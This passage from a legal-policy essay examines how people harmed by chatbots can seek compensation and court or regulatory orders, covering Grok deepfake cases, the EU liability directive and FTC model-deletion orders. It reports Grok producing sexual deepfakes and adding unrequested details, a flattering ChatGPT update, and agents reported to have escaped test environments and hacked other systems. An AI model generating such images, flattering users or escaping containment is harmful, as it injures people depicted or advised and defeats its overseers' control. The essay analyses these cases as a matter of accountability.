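People harmed in similar ways can seek redress together through a class action. In May 2026, iPhone buyers who said Apple had misled them about its AI features sought approval for a $250 million settlement, of which an estimated $70 million would go to lawyers, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Apple had made the same statements to all of its customers, but chatbot users have had different conversations, so a judge may decide that their claims differ too much to try together. A proposed class action by women whom Grok depicted in sexual images may test this. A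 judge has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Terms of service add another barrier. The terms OpenAI had in force for American consumers in 2025 sent most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opted out within 30 days. They also barred class actions and limited the company's liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater. Such terms don't bind someone like Suzanne Adams, who never accepted them, and courts often let minors out of contracts. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a California judge would not let Microsoft force one group of ChatGPT users into arbitration. That case was about competition and involved a different company, so it doesn't settle how far OpenAI could rely on its own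 terms against an injured user.

### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive will remove some of these obstacles. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Claimants must prove damage, a defect and the link between them, but don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognized harm to mental health. It does not include a damaged reputation or a purely financial loss, so the directive would not help Holmen or Moffatt.

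If Ruth lived in the EU and used a chatbot released after that date, a court could order the provider to disclose relevant evidence once she had shown that her claim was plausible. If the provider refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, she would only have to show that a defect or a causal link was likely, and the court would presume it unless the provider proved otherwise. This would help someone who had trouble finding out how the system worked, but it would not be enough for a claim with a probability of 0.375. The provider also could not use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability.

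The directive's rules on updates matter most for remedies. Normally a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defense if the defect comes from a software update it controls or from its failure to supply a needed safety update. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has that control. If it released an update in 2027 that made the chatbot flatter users, or left a dangerous behavior unrepaired, it couldn't escape liability by arguing that the chatbot was safe at launch. But a court can't treat a product as defective merely because a better version came out later, which protects companies that fix their products.

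Bad advice is less certain to count as a defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such from its definition of a product. A provider could argue that a chatbot's advice about tablets is like the column.

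Ruth could answer that a person wrote the column once, while a habit of agreeing with users is part of the software and appears in millions of conversations. The judge in Garcia's case made a similar distinction under American law, allowing claims about the design of Character.AI's app but not about the ideas its characters expressed. Ruth's answer works fairly well for complaints about flattery or a safeguard that fails in long conversations, but less well for complaints about a single wrong fact, such as a misstated dose.

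### What a provider owes its past users

The injured person has to start all of these routes. A provider that discovers a fault could instead look for the people affected. There is a good argument that the provider should, because it created the danger and knows when the faulty version was running and which accounts used it. The users don't know that anything was wrong. Sending them a message would cost the provider very little and could still help some of them avoid harm.

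Existing law gives some support for notifying people a chatbot may have harmed. Under a leading restatement of American product law, a seller has a duty to warn customers after a sale if it knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk that is serious enough to justify the effort. The people at risk must also be identifiable and probably unaware of the risk, and the seller must be able to reach them with a warning they can act on. A toaster manufacturer often doesn't know who owns its toasters, but a chatbot company has an account for most of its users. EU product-safety law already requires companies that recall consumer goods to directly notify every affected customer they can identify.

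The argument for paying past users is different. OpenAI released the flattering update despite its testers' unease and benefited from the episode by improving its release process, while the update may have harmed some users' health. It seems fair for the company to compensate them for at least part of that harm.

Providers have a serious objection to this: their liability could be unlimited. At the invented rate used earlier, about 28,600 people would have received seriously harmful encouragement during the four days of the flattering update. Paying each of them $50,000 would cost $1.43 billion. But most people don't act on bad advice. If one in a hundred came to harm, paying only those people the same amount would cost $14.3 million. A provider would owe the larger sum only if it had to pay everyone who received a bad answer, and few people argue for that. Providers could be required to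 notify all 28,600 people but pay only those who were injured.

Even notifying victims has drawbacks if the company has to search private conversations to find them. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of 500 million users would alert 250,000 people by mistake, nearly nine times as many as had received the harmful answers. Many people would also dislike the search itself. The company can avoid both problems by telling everyone who used the version during those days that it agreed with people too readily, and that they should check any decision about medicine or money that they made with its help. Most readers would ignore the message, but someone who had stopped taking her tablets four days earlier might act on it.

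The other objection is that a duty triggered by an admission would discourage companies from admitting anything. OpenAI voluntarily published its accounts of the flattery and the goblins, and without them outsiders would know much less about how chatbots go wrong. If every such account led to payments, companies might publish less detail or nothing at all.

Legislators could attach the duty to what a company knows, whether or not it publishes it, so that the company would gain nothing by keeping quiet. Someone would then need the power to inspect its records. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof that a defendant was at fault, so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. California's courts have not applied that rule to strict product liability, the main theory in the ChatGPT cases, so the state's legislature could extend the protection to repairs and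 notices in such claims.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that admitting mistakes need not lead to more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. New claims against it then fell, although malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in the state for part of that time. The result may not carry over to chatbot companies, because they are less likely to know who was harmed and how, while a doctor usually does.

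A compensation fund could deal with both the size of the liability and the difficulty of proof. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. A small tax on each dose pays for it, and claimants don't have to prove fault. For listed reactions that appear within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine was the cause. It also caps some payments.

A fund for chatbot injuries could also pay each person in proportion to the probability that the chatbot influenced them. In the example of the 40 people who stopped their tablets, it would pay each of them 37.5 percent of their loss. If everyone had lost the same amount, the total would equal full compensation for the 15 whom the chatbot had influenced. If Ruth had lost $20,000, she would get $7,500, whereas a court might give her nothing.

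Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, whose books it had downloaded without permission, shows that an AI company can pay a large group without examining each person's loss. The AI Law Wiki gives the amount as roughly $3,000 per work, in four installments. The lawyers in that case could draw up a list of books. In a chatbot case, a provider's logs could identify who had used a faulty version, but claimants would still need medical records and transcripts to show that it had hurt them. A compensation fund could also let companies escape larger claims for little money. For a death like the one the Raines are suing over, a capped payment would be a poor substitute for a trial, so a family should be able to refuse it and go to court.

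## Changes ordered by courts and regulators

A family that wins damages from a chatbot company has no say in what the chatbot tells other people. If the company won't change the chatbot, a court or regulator has to order the change.

### What an authority can order

A court can issue an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, and punish a company that disobeys. Regulators can issue orders under the laws they enforce, though they often negotiate the terms. In the United States, a company that settles with a regulator usually accepts a consent order, which it must obey even if it admits no wrongdoing.

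| Order | Example | How someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a behavior | Grok must not undress Dutch residents in pictures (Amsterdam, 2026) | Try to make the chatbot do it |
| Add safeguards | ChatGPT must check users' ages (Italy, 2023) | Look for the safeguard, then test whether it works |
| Suspend a service | OpenAI must stop processing Italian users' data (Italy, 2023) | Try to use the service |
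| Delete a model or its data | A photo app must delete its face-recognition models (United States, 2021) | Inspect the company's computers or rely on its sworn statement |
| Submit to an audit | A provider must open its model to European evaluators (possible since August 2026) | The authority takes part |

A suspension is the easiest of these orders to check, but it takes the service away from the people it was helping. An order to stop a behavior is hard to apply to a system whose answers depend partly on chance, although it sounds more precise than a suspension.

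### An order to prevent an outcome

The Dutch foundation Offlimits, which combats online sexual abuse, sued the companies behind Grok and X in February 2026. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the companies' lawyers wrote on March 6 that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still make intimate images of real people without their consent. The judgement also records that on March 9, the day the two sides met, Offlimits used a photograph of a real man to get Grok to make a video of him undressing.

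The judge found that the companies had contradicted themselves by arguing both that Grok could not produce sexual images of children and that guaranteeing 100 percent compliance was technically impossible. They had repeated Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok refused them, but the judge still had doubts. The companies had not tested prompts that mentioned children's ages, because the law forbids making such images.

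On March 26 the judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks the ban on undressing people. The companies must also confirm in writing how they have complied (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). Each of the three defendants owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day it breaks the order, up to €10 million.

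This is an order about outcomes, and no provider can be sure of meeting it while the feature is running. Suppose people ask Grok to undress Dutch residents 2,000 times a day, and its safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

where $p$ is the failure rate and $n$ the number of attempts. The company would break the order on about six days out of seven and reach the €10 million limit in less than four months. To keep the chance of a breach below 1 percent a day, it would need a failure rate of about one in 200,000. It would take some 600,000 test requests without a single failure to be reasonably sure of that.

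The judge answered that the companies would owe nothing if they really had made these images impossible, as they claimed. That is a fair reply to them, but it would not help a provider that admitted its safeguards occasionally fail, since it would be fined even with a very good filter.

Such a provider could still comply by switching the feature off. An outcome order is therefore reasonable for a function that the company can separate from the rest of the chatbot and that people can do without, such as editing photographs of strangers. It would work badly for Ruth, because if a judge ordered that her chatbot never encourage anyone to stop a prescribed medicine, the company could be sure of complying only by making it refuse every question about medicines, including whether stopping epilepsy tablets is dangerous.

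The Dutch order may also affect people outside the Netherlands, although the judge limited the ban to pictures of Dutch residents. Offlimits (2026) argues that because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives, it can no longer offer the feature anywhere in the world. Blocking users in the Netherlands would not satisfy the order, because someone in Texas can upload a photograph of a woman in Utrecht.

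### An order to take reasonable steps

An authority can instead order a company to take particular steps, such as adding a filter or testing each new version. The company can be sure it has complied, and an inspector can confirm that the filter exists, but it is harder to check whether the steps are good enough. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) lists several safeguards that xAI said it had added in January, which would have satisfied the judge if the only question had been whether the company had taken steps.

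A compromise is to order a maximum failure rate and have an outsider measure it with prompts the company has not seen. The test has to be large, or companies that comply could fail it. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 and the company must pass 3,000 prompts without a failure. A chatbot that fails once in 3,000 attempts has a third of the allowed failure rate, but it would fail this test 63 percent of the time. If the test instead used 30,000 prompts and allowed up to 20 failures, the same chatbot would almost always pass, while one exactly at the limit would pass less than 4 percent of the time.

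The order would also have to specify who writes the prompts, how often the auditor repeats the test, and how many harmless requests the chatbot may refuse. Without that limit, the company could pass by making the chatbot refuse everything. Testing for images of child abuse would require legal permission, since the testers might create illegal material.

### Jess Asato's claim against Grok's maker

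Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, wants existing sexualized images of her removed and a guarantee that Grok will not generate more. She had campaigned for a ban on apps that undress people in photographs, and on January 6, 2026, she condemned the use of Grok to do this. Users began prompting Grok for similar images of her around January 11, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

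Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) describes the images of Asato, the MP, that she says Grok generated. Some pictures showed her in a bikini with exaggerated breasts, and others showed her with a swastika or a hammer and sickle, or pregnant with quintuplets in a kitchen. The worst was a video, made from a television interview, in which a group of men surrounded her, drugged her with chloroform and lifted her skirt. Asato says that she and others reported the material to X, which repeatedly rejected their complaints and removed it only after a lawyer wrote to the company.

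On June 3 she sued xAI in the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breaches of data-protection law. Her lawyers argue that the company is responsible because of how it designed Grok. They allege that Grok's system prompt placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and included an instruction to "assume good intent." They also allege that xAI weakened earlier filters and that Grok added sexual details nobody had requested, including the lifted skirt.

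Asato asked for damages and a declaration that the company had acted unlawfully. In late July she also requested an order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018 that would require the company to erase all the images and adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" to keep Grok from depicting her or learning from her data.

The company has since changed its name from xAI to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence). Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that it denies liability in its defense, which is dated October 29 and became public in November. SpaceXSI removed images that broke its terms, including the chloroform video, but left others online. It argues that sensible viewers would recognize the remaining images as fictitious and implausible, so Asato can have no reasonable expectation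 of privacy in them. It also argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts" and that she is not entitled to the order. As of November 20, the court had not ruled on her request.

The argument about implausible images is strongest for the picture with the quintuplets. English courts have protected private information even when it was false, but those cases involved stories that readers might have believed. *Who answers for AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that nobody has tested these rules on generative AI output. The data-protection part of her claim may depend less on what viewers believed. The Amsterdam judge provisionally found that the video of the undressing man broke European data-protection law because Grok had processed a real person's face without his consent. British law uses much the same text, though the Dutch ruling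 does not bind a court in London.

Blaming the users is a weaker defense if Asato can prove that Grok added details on its own. She responded that the company "wants to have it both ways" because it built the model and published the pictures from an account it controls, yet presents itself as a bystander. The Amsterdam judge also thought a company could be ordered to prevent unlawful images whether or not it shared liability with the users who asked for them.

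Even if Asato wins, the order she wants would be hard to write and to obey. Section 167 lets a judge order a company to take steps "specified in the order." "Technical measures" are steps, but "effective" and "permanent" describe an outcome, so the judge would have to decide which measures to require. SpaceXSI can delete the copies on its own systems and on X, but not those that people have saved.

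To block every image of Asato, the company would need to recognize her face in uploaded photographs, which probably means storing a biometric profile of her. A filter against sexual edits of any real person would not need that profile and would protect other women too, but it would not stop the pictures with the swastika. Asato told WIRED that much of the material was not nude and that she objected to the lack of consent. A ban on all images of her would address that objection, though it might also block harmless satire about a politician.

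### Deleting a model

Deleting a model removes any chance that it will repeat the challenged behavior. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, developed this remedy in cases about improperly obtained data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected data from Facebook users by deception, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, though the firm had already gone bankrupt.

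In 2021 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The company had to delete both the pictures and the models. By then it had closed the app and changed its name to Paravision, and it said its newest model did not use the customers' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and the algorithms derived from them.

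These orders removed the benefit of breaking the rules, which deleting only the data would not have done, but they applied to small models with narrow purposes. Deleting the model behind a popular chatbot because of a fault in part of its training data would take the chatbot away from hundreds of millions of people. In 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked for the destruction of models that incorporated its articles. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy the pirated book files but not its models.

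GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT could reproduce much of them in answer to simple questions. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both because the model's weights contained the memorized lyrics and because the chatbot repeated them to users. It held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the answers. It ordered the company to stop the infringement, disclose information and pay damages, but rejected GEMA's claim that altered versions of the lyrics had violated the songwriters' personal rights. The ruling was open to appeal.

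If the weights themselves contain an unlawful copy of the lyrics, a filter stops only the infringement in the chatbot's answers. OpenAI would have to license the songs, remove them from the weights or stop using the model in Germany. Unlearning may not remove them, because a model can stop repeating a text and still retain it. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the weights of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures used in training. Whether a provider must repair the model or only its answers may therefore depend on the country and on how much the model memorized.

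### Italy's block and the fine that followed

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and that nothing kept out young children. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy.

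In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let users and non-users object to that use, provide a way to correct or erase false information, and ask for users' ages. OpenAI added a privacy notice, an objection form and an age question, and ChatGPT returned on April 28, about four weeks after the block.

The Garante's order quickly produced visible changes because it mostly required procedures, which a company can add without changing the model. It did less to improve accuracy. The Garante allowed OpenAI to erase false information if correcting it was technically impossible, and noyb's complaints show that the company still struggled with wrong answers about individuals years later.

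The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million. It also ordered the company to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media explaining how ChatGPT uses people's data. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, so the changes that OpenAI made in April 2023 to get ChatGPT back online outlasted it.

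### What the European Commission can order

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through the provider's interface or to the source code. It can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

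The Commission can also make a provider's own promises to reduce a risk binding. That would address a weakness of voluntary fixes, which a company can drop without telling anyone. Evaluators with access to the model could check the company's claims far better than Ruth can by typing messages.

These powers don't give users a complaints procedure, however. The duties on general-purpose models concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks. Companies that build products on a model have a specific right to complain to the Commission's AI Office about the model's provider. Ruth could complain to a national authority, but the Commission doesn't have to investigate her chatbot's advice about tablets.

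The Commission had not announced a fine or restriction under these powers by early December 2026. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The investigations would concern AI agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, not what chatbots tell their users.

The Commission's case against X under another law, the Digital Services Act, has been open since January 26. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X has published three annual risk assessments of its service, none of which mentions Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. An EU ban on tools that undress people took effect in the week the article appeared, and Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than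 enforcement of existing ones. The Grok case supports that doubt, since another ban adds little if the Commission takes most of a year to decide a case about images that were already illegal.

### American states

The eight state attorneys general suing OpenAI accuse it of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. Consumer-protection laws generally let a state ask for an injunction against a deceptive practice and a civil penalty for each violation. Some also let the state recover money for customers.

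An injunction against deception does not necessarily change the chatbot. OpenAI could stop deceiving parents by making ChatGPT safer or by no longer calling it safe. Dropping the claim is much cheaper, so states that want the chatbot to behave differently need an order that covers the product and requires safeguards for minors and someone to test those safeguards. The complaints' allegations that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicide would support such an order better than their allegations about advertising.

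Virginia and Oregon have also sued the makers of Grok, alleging that they made misleading claims and profited from images created without consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026).

Minnesota instead passed a law, in force from August 1, 2026, that prohibits companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts that the original photograph did not show. xAI sued to block the law, but in September a federal judge refused, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. On October 2 an appeals court temporarily suspended the law. News.at's *US-Gericht stoppt KI-Nacktbild-Verbot nach Klage von Musks* (2026) reports xAI's argument that the law violates the constitutional right to free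 speech.

### The dispute over ordered change

The best reason to order a change is that the company can't quietly undo it. Without an order, a provider can remove a line from its system prompt at any time, and a new model may lack an old fix. FTC orders often last 20 years, and a judge can hold a company in contempt for breaking an injunction. An order can also give outsiders the right to check compliance, as when the Amsterdam judge required the companies to explain in writing how they had complied. The companies write that explanation themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

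Some orders come quickly, although critics object that they are slow. Offlimits used a fast procedure for urgent cases and got its order 50 days after its first letter to the companies, and the Garante stopped ChatGPT in Italy within days. Asato, who is asking for a full judgment on untested law, has waited longer. Her images appeared in January, and by late November she had received a written defense but no ruling. A threatened order can also speed up changes that a company then describes as voluntary, as Ofcom's pressure on X probably did.

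A fixed order can also stay in force after the system it was written for has changed. If a judge required a particular filter, the company might have to keep it after a better one became available. An order that sets a maximum failure rate avoids this, and either side can ask the court to revise it.

The more serious objection is that a power to correct chatbots is also a power to decide what they say. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, claiming that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might be a deceptive business practice. Attorneys general also use deceptive-practices law against false claims of safety, and a company might change a political answer to avoid the expense of a lawsuit.

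Defenders of court orders can reply that a judge must hear both sides and give reasons, and that the company can appeal. None of this happened when America.gov's answers changed within hours. Informal pressure is more dangerous than an injunction in that the public may never learn of it. This defense of court orders is convincing when they target acts that are already illegal, such as digitally undressing a real person without consent. It is less convincing for rules against misleading or harmful answers in general, because an official can call almost any unwelcome opinion misleading or harmful. Legislators could reduce the risk by letting regulators order tests and safeguards themselves, while leaving to the courts any order about what a chatbot may say.
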